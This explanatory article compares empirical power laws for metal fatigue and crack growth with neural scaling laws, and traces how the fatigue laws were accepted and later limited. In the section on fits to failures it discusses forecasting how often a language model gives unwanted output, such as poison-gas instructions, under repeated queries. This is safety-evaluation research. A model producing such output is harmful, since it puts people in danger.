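# Fatigue laws for metals compared with scaling laws for neural networks

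## What do the fatigue laws and the neural scaling laws state?

Fatigue is the cracking and eventual failure of a material under repeated loads, each too small to break it alone. An axle may snap after a few million turns under a load it carried easily on the first turn. Engineers use two empirical formulas, Basquin's law and the Paris law, to estimate how long a metal part will last. Both are power laws, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Over the past decade, machine learning researchers have also fitted power laws to neural networks, the adjustable mathematical functions behind current artificial intelligence. The first of these described the networks' average error, and more recent ones describe how often the networks misbehave.

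A power law has the form y = c·x^p. Taking logarithms gives log y = log c + p·log x, so the relation plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a slope equal to the exponent p. Doubling x changes y by the same factor whatever the starting value of x. This is why people are tempted to extend a power law past the last measurement and expect, for example, that a rule that held from 1 to 100 will also hold from 100 to 10,000.

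### Stress and the number of cycles to failure

To measure fatigue, a laboratory takes a batch of nominally identical specimens, loads each one up and down between fixed limits, and counts the cycles until it cracks or breaks. Stress is force per unit of area, here in megapascals (MPa). A plot of the stress level S against the number of cycles to failure N is an S-N curve. At high stresses, where specimens last fewer than about ten thousand cycles, the metal deforms permanently on every cycle and the curve flattens. At low stresses some specimens outlast the test. Between these ends the points fall near a straight line on log-log axes, and the formula for that line carries the name of Basquin (1910), in *The exponential law of endurance tests*:

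N = c · S^(−k)

The constants c and k come from fitting the test results and are specific to the material, its condition and the type of loading.

A plausible value of k for a smooth steel part is 10. If such a part survives a million cycles at 200 MPa, the law predicts that at 220 MPa it will survive 1.1^(−10) = 0.386 times as many, or 386,000. A 10% rise in stress cuts the life by about 61%, and a 10% drop, to 180 MPa, nearly triples it. So an engineer who knows the stress only to within 10% can predict the life only to within a factor of two or three, even without other sources of error.

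Handbooks often write the same law with stress as a power of life. The exponent is then −1/k, or −0.1 in this example, which makes the dependence look weak even though the metal's behavior is the same.

The line also runs through the middle of the results, so roughly half of nominally identical parts under identical loads fail before the life it gives. Engineers call the spread in their lives scatter and allow for it by dividing the life on the line by a scatter factor.

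Few parts in service see one constant stress. For mixed loads, engineers use Miner's rule, the assumption that each cycle uses up a fixed fraction of the life and that the part fails when the fractions add up to one:

n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + … = 1

Here n₁ is the number of cycles applied at the first stress level, and N₁ is the number the part would survive at that level alone. Suppose the steel part above runs for 500,000 cycles at 200 MPa, which uses half its life. The remaining half would last 193,000 cycles at 220 MPa. The rule makes the large but convenient assumption that the order of heavy and light loads doesn't matter. Real load histories are irregular, so engineers first sort the record into complete cycles of various sizes and then add up the fractions of life used.

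### The growth of a crack

An S-N curve gives life as a single number, from the first load to the break. Paris (1962), in *The Growth Of Cracks Due To Variations In Load*, divided that life into the start of a crack, its growth, and the sudden fracture in the last cycle. He noted that microscope studies of polished laboratory specimens mostly found cracks within the first 5% of the life. He also cited a study of aircraft components in which more than 90% of failures began at crack-like flaws or at gouges where adjoining parts had rubbed. For parts like these, crack growth takes up nearly all of the life. Growth also determines how long a structure can stay in use after an inspector finds a crack.

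The difficulty is to find a measure of load for a cracked part. In elastic theory the stress at the tip of a perfectly sharp crack is infinite, whatever the load, so the stress at the tip is useless for the purpose. What stays finite is the strength of the stress field around the tip, the stress intensity factor K. Its change over one load cycle, from the minimum to the maximum, is the stress intensity range:

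ΔK = Y · Δσ · √(πa)

Δσ is the stress range in the component away from the crack, and a is the crack length, or half the length for a crack in the middle of a plate. Y corrects for geometry. It is 1 for a central crack in a very wide plate and, according to the textbook *Mechanics of Materials 2*, 1.12 for a crack growing in from an edge. ΔK is measured in MPa√m. A long crack under a light load can have the same ΔK as a short crack under a heavy one, and the working assumption is that both then grow at the same speed.

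The Paris law makes that speed, the growth in crack length per cycle, a power of ΔK:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

C and m again come from tests. *Incomplete self-similarity and fatigue-crack growth* (Ritchie, 2005) reports that m is typically between 2 and 4 for ductile metals, approaches 10 for metals of low toughness, and is higher still for ceramics. The full plot of growth rate against ΔK is S-shaped, with a straight middle section that usually spans about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ metres per cycle. Below this range, growth is slower than the line predicts and eventually stops, while above it growth is faster as the part nears fracture.

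Because ΔK depends on a, the crack speeds up as it lengthens, and to get a life one has to integrate. Inserting the formula for ΔK and separating the variables gives

dN = da / [C · (YΔσ√π)^m · a^(m/2)]

and for m = 3, with the crack growing from a₀ to a₁,

N = 2 · (1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁) / [C · (YΔσ√π)³]

Suppose C = 10⁻¹¹ (for metres per cycle and MPa√m), the stress range is 100 MPa, Y = 1, and the crack grows from 1 mm to 25 mm. The bracket in the denominator is 10⁻¹¹ × 177.2³, or 5.57 × 10⁻⁵. The numerator, with lengths in metres, is 2 × (31.62 − 6.32) = 50.6. Dividing the two gives a life of about 909,000 cycles.

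If the crack starts at 0.5 mm, the life becomes about 1.38 million cycles, of which some 470,000 are spent growing from 0.5 mm to 1 mm. Doubling the final crack length to 50 mm adds only about 7% to the life. The result therefore depends heavily on the length that is hardest to measure, that of the smallest crack an inspector might have missed. The calculation also applies the fitted line below the straight stretch that Ritchie describes. The computed growth rate at 0.5 mm is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per cycle, and the crack stays below that stretch for roughly its first 235,000 cycles.

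Life depends less steeply on stress here than in the S-N example. With the two lengths fixed, life varies as Δσ^(−3), so a 10% rise in the stress range shortens it by 25%.

### Loss and the neural scaling law

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. The pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the tokens which really do come next receive higher probabilities. The loss measures how far short the model falls. It is the average, over text kept out of training, of the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token:

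L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(correct token)

where the sum runs over all T tokens of the text. A model that assigned the correct token a probability of one in eight every time would have a loss of log 8, about 2.08. A perfect oracle would score zero.

Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, surveyed more than 50 studies and found power laws to be the commonest form of scaling law, usually with parameters and training data as the inputs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call one version the most widely used. It became popular through Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

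L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The notation conflicts with that of the fatigue laws. Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the lowest possible loss, that of an ideal predictor, and it is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the loss added because the model has finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added because it is trained on finite data for a finite time. Hoffmann and colleagues used more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to work out how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more text.

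These exponents are small. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-analysis of the same experiments, puts α at 0.348 and β at 0.366, compared with the original estimates of 0.339 and 0.285. With α = 0.348, doubling the number of parameters reduces the size penalty by 21%, and halving the penalty takes a model more than seven times as large. An earlier formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) has no floor and relates loss directly to computing power, with an exponent of about 0.052, so ten times the computing power lowers the loss by 11%.

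As with Basquin's law, the effect of an error depends on which quantity is calculated from the other. When a developer predicts the loss from the computing power, a moderate error in the computing power changes the predicted loss only slightly. Calculating the computing power needed to reach a given loss involves an exponent of about 19, so an error of 1% in the loss becomes an error of about 21% in the computing power.

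### Fits to failures

Loss is an average over ordinary text, so a model with a very low loss can still explain how to make a poison gas in response to one query in a hundred thousand. A failure fit is a power law or similar curve fitted to how often or how badly a network misbehaves.

The clearest example is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions, so a test without a single failure proves little. But a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and a query it refuses once may produce unwanted output on the five-hundredth try. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each test query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query makes the model produce a specified unwanted output. Even when the model passes on every query, these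 small probabilities can show a trend.

The trend they fit is in the upper tail. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Under their assumption about the shape of the tail,

−log Q(n) = K · n^(−c)

with K and c fitted to the ten highest values in the test set. To see what extrapolation means here, take invented figures. Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the one-in-1,000 query has 1 in 1,000. The negative logarithm has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75 for each tenfold increase in n. Two more steps of 0.75 bring it to 3.89, so the forecast for the one-in-100,000 query is an elicitation probability of about 2%. Nobody has yet seen such a query.

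Unlike a forecast of loss, this depends on the size of the sample. More test text gives a more precise estimate of the loss but doesn't change the loss itself. More queries raise what Jones and colleagues call worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among all the queries sent, because a larger sample reaches further into the tail. The chance of seeing the output at least once also grows with the number of queries. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, that chance is 63%.

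A failure fit resembles an S-N curve more than the loss formula does, because risk rises with exposure in both. But each load cycle can lengthen the crack and so change the part, whereas a query does not change the model in these tests.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

All of these fits look persuasive partly because they are plotted on log-log axes. On an axis that spans six powers of ten, an error of a factor of two takes up 5% of the length. Almost any smooth curve is also nearly straight over a short enough range.

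Paris reviewed several rival laws of crack growth, including one by Head, in which the growth rate rises as the 3/2 power of crack length, and one by Frost and Dugdale, in which it rises in proportion to crack length. Each law predicts a straight line when the data are plotted in suitable coordinates. Data from a single test could fit both laws, though they contradict each other, because any one test covered less than a tenfold range of growth rates, too little to fix a slope. When Paris plotted a whole series of tests on one aluminium alloy together, the slope was near 4, where the rival laws implied 2 or 3. Paris and Erdogan concluded in *A Critical Analysis of Crack Propagation Laws* that a growth law may need to agree with many specimens over many orders of magnitude before anyone calls it valid.

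*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) gives the general warning that straightness on a log-log plot is "a necessary but by no means sufficient condition" for a power law. That paper is about distributions, which describe how often values of each size occur. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* distinguishes these from power-law relations between two quantities, such as Newton's law of gravity. Basquin's law, the Paris law and the loss formula are relations, so the warning applies to them by analogy. It applies directly to the failure fit of Jones and colleagues, which describes the tail of a distribution.

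A neural scaling law can be missed if too few training settings are tried, because small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues saw no law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256.

The floor E adds a further difficulty that the basic forms of Basquin's law and the Paris law do not have. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points out that fitting a power law to a loss is not in general the same as fitting a line on a log-log plot. On such a plot, the raw loss curves as it nears E. Subtracting E makes it a straight line, but E must itself be estimated.

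A small error in the estimated floor can cause a large error in extrapolation. Suppose the true loss curve is L = 1 + x^(−0.3), and measurements at x = 1, 10 and 100 give 2.00, 1.50 and 1.25. After the correct floor of 1 is subtracted, the points lie exactly on a line with slope −0.30 on log-log axes. If 0.9 is subtracted instead, they lie close to a line with slope −0.25. The formula for that line matches the two outer points and misses the middle one by less than 1.5%, so a plot of the data would barely separate it from the true curve. But the true curve reaches a loss of 1.02 at x of about 460,000, while the other reaches it at about 7,600, a sixtyfold difference.

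Fits to real data are similarly loose. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a single power law fitted to a set of training runs has a floor of 1.042. A formula with two power-law terms follows the curvature of the same data better and has a floor of 0.106. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built a synthetic data set and found two curves that both fitted it with errors within 1% of the lowest achievable. At 300 times the range of the data, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the computing power needed to reach a given loss.

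Comparing a power law with a rival formula is a better test than judging the fitted line by eye. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that power laws in the amount of data had squared errors 50 to 100 times smaller than exponential curves did. But an exponential is easy to improve on, so this result does not establish which power law is right or how far it extends. Researchers also do not always have a strong reason for the formula they start from. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) lists intuition, earlier papers, existing code and the data at hand among the possible reasons.

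Yet people fly in aircraft whose inspection schedules depend on integrals like the one above, so something besides a straight line must justify confidence in those schedules, possibly the mechanism of crack growth. If the physics of a crack tip makes growth depend on ΔK roughly as the Paris law states, engineers have a reason to expect the line to continue and some idea of where it should stop. A fit alone provides neither, because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states, a fitted power law summarises a regime and does not by itself identify the mechanism.

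The support may instead come from the data, which include a century of tests to failure across many alloys and many orders of magnitude, in conditions close to those the part will face in service. The remaining possibility is that it comes from engineering practice, which has little to do with the curve. Engineers divide the predicted life by a safety margin and have parts inspected for cracks. With a large enough margin and enough inspections, a part could be retired intact even if the law were wrong by a factor of several.

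The answer matters for neural networks because it affects what people who rely on the fits need. If reliability comes from understanding the mechanism, they need a theory of why loss or failure should follow a power law. If it comes from data, they need more training runs and more queries, spread over a wider range. If it comes mostly from safety margins, a better curve may be the wrong thing to look for.

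## How did the fatigue laws win acceptance, and what limits were found later?

Engineers were designing parts against fatigue about fifty years before Basquin's law. In the 1840s railway axles were breaking in service, and the broken ends showed no visible stretching or bending. One such break, on a locomotive near Versailles in May 1842, killed dozens of people. People thought vibration had turned the iron crystalline, or even blamed the Earth's magnetism. August Wöhler, a Prussian railway engineer, later remarked that it took a while for anyone to settle on the simpler explanation that the axles were too weak.

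Schütz (1996), in *A History of Fatigue*, describes how Wöhler began by measuring the loads on the axles in service. Over 22,000 km of ordinary journeys, a system of levers scratched the bending of the axle onto a zinc plate. The largest load was a third higher than the load at rest. Wöhler estimated that an axle bore such a load less than once a mile and that its bearings would wear out after about 200,000 miles, so the axle had to survive 200,000 bends of that size. He had no fatigue tests yet, so he had to estimate the load an axle could withstand that many times.

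He ran the tests from 1860 on machines he designed himself. By 1870 he had concluded that the swing in stress during each cycle matters most for the life of a part, and that a higher peak stress reduces the swing the metal can endure. He also proposed a safety factor of two on static strength and another of two on fatigue strength. He required separate tests for riveted and keyed joints because his figures did not cover them.

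Wöhler left his results in tables. His successor Spangenberg plotted them as curves on ordinary axes, and in 1910 Basquin plotted the finite-life part on logarithmic axes and wrote the formula. Most of the constants Basquin listed came from Wöhler's tests, by then 50 to 60 years old, from which Schütz infers that few new data had appeared in between. So Basquin's law compactly summarized results that engineers already had. It also owed little to any theory of how metal cracks. In 1903 Ewing and Humfrey had seen under a microscope that fatigue cracks start in slip bands, thin zones where layers of a crystal slide over each other, but the formula has no term for slip.

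### Paris at Boeing

The Paris law met more resistance because it rested on an idea that many specialists thought impossible. Boeing gave Paul Paris a summer job in 1955 and asked him to study fracture, so that its 707 airliner would not fail as the British Comets had. In his memoir, *A Brief History of the Crack Tip Stress Intensity Factor*, Paris recalls reading about 120 papers in his first weeks and finding that only those of George Irwin, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, made sense to him. In 1957 he saw Irwin's equations for the stress field around a crack tip and proposed that the changes in K during a load cycle determine how fast a crack grows, though he had no data to test the idea. If he was right, engineers could measure crack growth in simple flat plates in a laboratory and apply the result to a crack of a different shape in an aircraft.

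By 1959 Paris had measurements from three independent sources on two aluminium alloys, 2024 and 7075. *Service load fatigue damage* (Paris, Tada and Donald, 1999) reports growth rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻² inches per cycle, a 100,000-fold range. The tests also differed in most other ways. According to the original paper, quoted in *Fatigue* (Suo, 2014), the plates were 1.8 to 12 inches wide, the machines loaded them 50 to 2,000 times a minute, and the peak stresses varied fivefold. Yet when Paris plotted growth rate against K, the points for each alloy gathered around a single curve.

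Three leading journals rejected the paper. The reviewers objected that fatigue depends on permanent (plastic) deformation, whereas K comes from a theory of purely elastic material. But the plots contradicted this objection, and when the plastic zone at the crack tip is small, the surrounding elastic field controls what happens inside it. The paper finally came out in January 1961 in *The Trend in Engineering*, a periodical of the University of Washington, where Paris had been teaching. *Paris's Law celebrates 60 years* (University of Washington, 2021) reports that the paper has since been cited more than 15,000 times.

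Opposition continued after publication. In the late 1960s an outside panel reviewing Boeing's studies for an American supersonic airliner rejected the method, saying "it simply won't work". A federal agency that paid for much of the country's fatigue research repeatedly said it had no interest, though after 1970 it became the largest funder of such work. These stories come from Paris and colleagues, so they give one side. Paris and colleagues also report that Boeing's own managers supported the idea from the start and that a small group there spent most of its time on it. Boeing had a reason to want the method because it had an airliner to certify, and it could check the method with its own crack-growth tests.

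The early data supported the use of K more strongly than the power law. Paris treated the two separately in his 1962 dissertation. To test the assumption that equal changes in K mean equal crack growth, he used plates in which the load acted directly on the faces of the crack. K falls as the crack lengthens in this arrangement, whereas it rises in an ordinary test, but the measured growth rates still lay in the same band as the others. The fourth-power line was a further, empirical step, and the evidence for it was uneven. The main series on 7075 aluminium had 116 measurements, but one of the steels had only seven. He thought that integrating the measured curve directly was a more accurate way to calculate fatigue life than using the formula.

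### The discussion of 1963

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers was one of the bodies whose journals had turned down the first paper. In December 1963 it published the critical analysis by Paris and Erdogan, with comments from two other specialists. One of them, W. E. Anderson, ran the Boeing group and had co-written the 1961 paper.

Anderson thanked the authors for their warning about generalising from limited data, then applied it to their own analysis. They had drawn one line with an exponent of 4, but he read the same points as two stretches with an exponent of 5, joined by a short section near 10⁻⁵ inches per cycle where the exponent dropped to about 2. He tentatively suggested that hard particles of roughly that size in the alloys might hold a crack back when its advance per cycle is about as long as a particle. He ended by half-jokingly advising the authors to give up their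 search for power laws, because the proposed exponents kept rising, which made the lines on their plots flatter, and a completely flat line would mean there was no relation.

Exponents of 4 and 5 are hard to tell apart over the measured range, but their predictions diverge quickly beyond it. If ΔK rises to ten times its value at the last measured point, an exponent of 5 predicts ten times as much crack growth per cycle as an exponent of 4.

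The other commentator, A. J. McEvily of the Ford Motor Company, had reached an exponent of 4 for high-strength aluminium alloys by a different argument, but his data for a series of copper alloys suggested about 6. He thought the difference arose because some of the copper specimens had carried such high stress that the whole uncracked section was deforming plastically. He added that no simple power law could hold at very low loads, since a crack needs some minimum stress to grow.

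In their reply, Paris and Erdogan found Anderson's explanation of the jog plausible and saw it as a reason to study what happens inside the metal. But they wrote that they had not needed such studies to reach their conclusions, and that the broad trend of the data still held. The copper result was what they would expect, because an elastic quantity must lose its meaning once most of the specimen yields. So from the beginning, the law was stated to apply only while the nominal stress stayed below the yield point, and there was no agreed mechanism to explain it.

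The fourth power did not last as a general rule. Ciavarella, Paggi and Carpinteri (2008), in *One, no one, and one hundred thousand crack propagation laws*, recount that the exponent became a free constant because other data gave values of 2 or 3. This made the law easier to fit but less informative, because each new metal had to be tested to find the exponent that a universal fourth power would have predicted.

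### Cracks that stop growing

Under a power law, a crack grows at any ΔK above zero. With an exponent of 4, each halving of ΔK cuts the growth rate to a sixteenth of its previous value, but never to zero. Elastic theory seemed to support this. Schijve (2003), in *Fatigue of structures and materials in the 20th century*, points out that any sharp crack under load should have very high stress and some plastic deformation at its tip, so it is not obvious why it should ever stop.

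In 1965 B. Lindner, a master's student at Lehigh University, measured crack growth in 7075 aluminium at rates down to near 10⁻¹⁰ inches per cycle. Below about 10⁻⁸ inches per cycle, the data departed from the power-law line, and growth appeared to stop at a nonzero ΔK, now known as the threshold. That rate is about a quarter of a nanometre per cycle, close to the distance between neighbouring atoms in aluminium, so any slower rate must be an average over cycles in which much of the crack front does not advance.

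Earlier experimenters had little chance of seeing this. At 10⁻¹⁰ inches per cycle, a crack takes 100 million cycles to grow a hundredth of an inch. That is 39 days at 1,800 cycles a minute, a common test speed at the time. Engineers at a testing-machine company helped Lindner reach higher speeds.

The discovery gave engineers better grounds for leaving the smallest loads out of their calculations and tests, which saves a great deal of work because an aircraft meets enormous numbers of them. But later experiments showed that the threshold shifts with the ratio of minimum to maximum load, and in his memoir Paris describes its true level as still in dispute. Ignoring the threshold is safe for long cracks, at least, because the law then predicts growth where there is none and engineers retire the part early.

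### Cracks that close under tension

Engineers already knew in 1962 that a change in load level delays crack growth. They also knew that a higher average load speeds it up somewhat, though Paris judged this effect secondary. Neither effect fits a law in which ΔK alone determines the growth rate. In his dissertation, Paris considered contact between the crack's faces only under compressive loads, and he proposed ignoring that part of the cycle. People assumed that the crack was open whenever the part was in tension.

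In the late 1960s Wolf Elber, a graduate student in Sydney, found that a fatigue crack can close while the metal is still in tension. He had grown a crack in the middle of an aluminium sheet and was cutting through the metal on either side to look at the crack surfaces. After the first cut, the sheet distorted strangely. Elber realised that the crack had left a trail of permanently stretched metal along its faces, and that this extra material makes them meet early as the load falls.

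He then measured how far the crack opened as the load rose. At first the opening did not increase in proportion to the load, because parts of the crack were still pressed together, and beyond a certain stress it did. If only the part of the cycle with an open tip drives growth, ΔK in the Paris law has to shrink to an effective value:

ΔK_eff = (0.5 + 0.4R) · ΔK

Here R is the minimum stress divided by the maximum. The numbers were fitted to data for 2024 aluminium, and other metals gave different ones. When the load falls to zero in every cycle, R is 0 and only half the range contributes to crack growth. When the load falls to half its maximum, R is 0.5 and 70% of the range contributes. With an exponent of 3 in the growth law, a crack at R = 0.5 grows 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as fast as one at R = 0 with the same ΔK, so the formula accounts for much of the effect of average load.

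Closure could also explain the delays. A single heavy load stretches an unusually large patch of metal ahead of the crack. As the crack grows through this patch, its faces press together sooner, so the ordinary loads that follow have less effect until the crack has grown past the patch.

Elber's work on crack closure was received much as Paris's work had been ten years earlier. Elber recalls in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1983) that the first American reviewer rejected his thesis, and that continued disbelief led him to publish a defensive paper setting out the critical experiment. Paris heard about closure from Elber over dinner in Germany in 1968 and immediately thought it extremely important. *The significance of fatigue crack closure* (Elber, 1971), a fuller paper that Elber had presented at a meeting in Toronto the year before, began to win over the sceptics.

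Engineers changed their methods before the explanation for delayed crack growth after heavy loads was settled. After the loss of an F-111 fighter-bomber, they needed crack-growth predictions for that aircraft's mix of loads, and calculations that left out the delays gave lives too short to be usable. Wheeler's method slowed the computed crack growth while the crack crossed the plastic zone of a heavy load, and engineers adjusted the amount of slowing until the result agreed with tests under the same loads. Later computer models included closure, which Wheeler's method did not, but Elber expected many industries to keep using simpler, less accurate theories because only aerospace needed the extra accuracy enough to pay for it.

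The closure account has since needed correction too. Paris and two colleagues report precise measurements by one of them, Donald, showing that near the threshold, some of the load cycle still affects the crack tip after the crack has supposedly closed. A crack spends most of its cycles at its lowest growth rates, so this affects predicted fatigue lives. They also say that the problem of adding up crack growth under varied loads, which Paris had tried to solve in his dissertation, was still not fully resolved 36 years later.

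### Short cracks

Near the threshold and after heavy loads, long cracks grow more slowly than the basic line predicts. In 1975, however, Pearson published measurements in which small surface cracks grew much faster than long ones at nominally the same ΔK. Newman (1998), in *The merging of fatigue and fracture mechanics concepts*, puts the boundary between small and long cracks at a length of about half a millimetre. Other investigators confirmed the effect and found small cracks growing at ΔK below the threshold, where a long crack would not grow.

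This undermined the idea that had supported the Paris law in its early tests, that equal K means equal growth. That holds only if the plastic zone is small compared with the crack. In a crack a few hundredths of a millimetre long, the plastic zone is a slip band that may be as long as the crack itself, and Schijve considers it questionable to use K there. Such a crack may also lie within one or two of the metal's crystal grains. It can grow quickly through a grain and then stall at the boundary, so measured growth rates scatter widely.

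The error can be serious because a part's cracks are small for so much of its life. In a test programme shared among several laboratories, Newman and Edwards tracked cracks in polished, notched specimens of 2024 aluminium by repeatedly taking plastic casts of the surface. Growth from a length of 0.02 mm to failure took up 80 to 90% of the life. The error also matters when the starting crack is larger. The worked example in the previous section gave 1.38 million cycles for a crack starting at 0.5 mm, including 470,000 to reach 1 mm. If the crack grew three times as fast between 0.5 and 1 mm, the total would drop to about 1.07 million.

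In response, researchers began to calculate fatigue lives from the size of the flaws in the metal, using growth rates measured on small cracks. Newman reports reasonable success for several alloys and argues that small cracks behave normally and that the long-crack threshold is the anomaly. Schijve found the published predictions for microcracks not always convincing. For parts with very long lives or rapid vibration, in which cracks stay tiny most of the time, Ciavarella and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set safe inspection intervals by calculating crack growth. Designers of such parts go back to thresholds and fatigue limits, a partial return to the S-N curve.

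### Failures after ten million cycles

The S-N curve had a problem at low stress. In many tests on steel the curve levelled off there, and engineers called that level the endurance limit. Suo's lecture notes still give the textbook version, in which a steel bar loaded below the limit can survive an infinite number of cycles, while aluminium has no such limit and eventually fails.

The evidence for infinite life below the endurance limit was rather thin. *The Statistical Nature of the Endurance Limit* describes the usual procedure. A laboratory tested one specimen at a high stress and each of the next at a lower one, until after five or six tests a specimen lasted about ten million cycles. The whole curve was often based on as few as ten specimens. Ten million cycles is also less than it sounds, since a railway axle with wheels 0.9 m across turns that many times in about 28,000 km, not much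 further than Wöhler's measuring journeys.

The stopping point depended more on how long tests took than on how the metal behaved. At 50 cycles a second, ten million cycles take a little over two days and a billion take 231 days. Machines that vibrate a specimen about 20,000 times a second cut the time for a billion cycles to 14 hours. In longer tests, from the 1980s onwards, some high-strength steels broke after hundreds of millions of cycles at stresses that would have counted as safe under the usual procedure. Many of the cracks had started at hard inclusions inside the metal, whereas fatigue cracks normally start at the surface.

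Schijve draws the narrower conclusion that survival to ten million cycles establishes a strength for that number of cycles, but does not by itself establish a fatigue limit. Some engineers state the number of cycles when they quote a limit. Schijve still regards the limit as important for machinery that must never fail. In some cases the limit also has a physical basis, since microscopic cracks can form at low stress and then stop at a grain boundary. But at ten million cycles, a specimen whose cracks have stopped for good looks the same as one that would have broken at 200 million.

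Engineers found these limits mostly by taking measurements nobody had taken before. They used faster machines, studied smaller cracks and ran longer tests, and Elber used a saw. They could not tell from the fitted lines where the laws would fail, or whether errors beyond the data would be on the safe side. By the time Pearson's results appeared, the US Air Force had already made crack-growth calculations a basis for aircraft design. It relied on a correlation that held across many tests, although the mechanism was only partly understood. That understanding is still incomplete, and Suo notes that after well over a century of study no method can predict fatigue from first principles.

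## How much of the fatigue laws follows from the physics of cracks?

Most fatigue cracks in metal begin in the slip bands that Ewing and Humfrey saw in 1903. Under a load too small to stretch the whole part, layers of crystal slide mostly in grains at the surface, which have no metal on one side to hold them back. Damage builds up because reversing the load doesn't return the layers exactly to their old positions. Schijve gives two reasons for this. Sliding hardens the band, so some of the crystal defects that carry the movement get stuck. Each slip also exposes a tiny step of fresh metal, which quickly oxidises. Over many cycles, the band pushes ridges out of the surface and opens crevices in it, and a crevice deepens into a crack.

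A new crack follows slip bands, then turns perpendicular to the tension and grows by a different process. *Mechanisms of fatigue-crack propagation in ductile and brittle solids* (Ritchie, 1999) describes one cycle of this later growth. As the load rises, the metal at the tip shears along two sets of planes at about 45 degrees to the crack, which blunts the tip and creates new surface. As the load falls, the tip sharpens again, but most of the shear does not reverse, so the crack is slightly longer at the end of the cycle.

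Each cycle can leave a fine ridge, or striation, on the fracture surface. Electron microscopes made these ridges visible around 1960, and researchers who mixed large and small loads in one test found one striation for each cycle, so an investigator can measure the growth per cycle on a part that has already broken. However, some metals show no clear striations, and very low stresses leave ridges too faint to see. Growth is also less regular than it looks from the ridges. In *Striation lines in intermittent fatigue crack growth in an Al alloy* (2023), the crack tip advanced in many small jumps and a few large ones, so the growth rate in the Paris law is an average over uneven steps.

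### Why small specimens can stand in for large structures

Blunting and resharpening are plastic processes, yet the Paris law describes them with K, a quantity from elastic theory. Whether that is legitimate depends on how far the plastic deformation spreads. In the notes *Fatigue Crack Propagation*, Anand and Parks (2004) give the elastic stress at a small distance r from the tip as

σ ≈ K / √(2πr)

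times a factor that depends only on direction. Setting this equal to the yield stress σ_y, at which the metal starts to deform permanently, gives a rough size for the plastic zone:

r_p ≈ K² / (2πσ_y²)

A laboratory plate and a much larger panel are made of the same aluminium alloy, with a yield stress of 350 MPa. The plate has a central crack of half-length 5 mm and carries 100 MPa, while the panel has a crack of half-length 20 mm and carries 50 MPa. In both, K is 12.5 MPa√m and the plastic zone reaches about 0.2 mm ahead of the tip. Around each plastic zone is a ring of elastic metal, still close to the tip compared with the length of the crack, where the stresses follow the formula above. These stresses are the same in the plate and the panel, so the two rings load the metal inside them identically. Whatever happens inside, however complicated, should therefore happen at the same rate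 in both.

This argument doesn't depend on a model of slip or blunting, so later corrections to those models have not overturned it. It holds only if the plastic zone is small, a condition called small-scale yielding. Suo (2014) gives the typical size of the region where elastic theory fails as nanometres in glass and millimetres in steel, so a steel specimen must be much larger than a glass one. According to Ritchie, the American standard for toughness tests in effect limits the plastic zone to about one-fifteenth of the specimen's dimensions.

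Strictly, both the minimum and the maximum of K have to match, so Suo presents Paris's hypothesis as the claim that crack growth per cycle is some function of the two. ΔK dominates in ductile metals because it controls the damage ahead of the crack tip, while the maximum acts mostly through contact between the crack faces behind the tip. Alderliesten (2016), in *How proper similitude can improve our understanding of crack closure and plasticity*, questions whether the quantities usually matched are appropriate.

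A similar idea arose independently in research on rubber. According to a comment on an online tribute to Paris by Ciavarella, Thomas showed in 1958 that crack growth per cycle in rubber depends on the energy release rate, which is the elastic energy freed per unit of new crack area. In a linear elastic material, this rate equals K²/E, where E is the stiffness, or Young's modulus.

The size argument also explains why the law has a lower limit. At a K of 3 MPa√m, the plastic zone in the aluminium alloy above is about 0.012 mm long, no bigger than a small grain. Crack growth then depends on the size and orientation of individual grains rather than on an average over many. Near the law's upper limit, the maximum K approaches the metal's toughness, K_Ic, the value at which the crack runs through the part in a single loading. The metal then begins to tear or split as well as blunt.

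### An exponent of 2

The blunting process leads to a prediction of the exponent. Leaving out numerical factors, the faces of an elastic crack stand about K√r/E apart at a distance r behind the tip. At the edge of the plastic zone, r is about K²/σ_y². Substituting this gives the opening of the tip:

opening ≈ (K/E) · (K/σ_y) = K² / (σ_y · E)

If the crack advances by a fixed fraction of the change in opening on each cycle, then

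da/dN ≈ β · ΔK² / (2σ₀E)

so m = 2. Here σ₀ is the stress at which the metal flows, close to the yield stress. The factor of 2 allows for unloading, during which the metal has to go from yielding in tension to yielding in compression. β represents how efficiently the tip blunts and how much of the slip is irreversible, and Ritchie's 1999 review puts it between 0.1 and 0.5.

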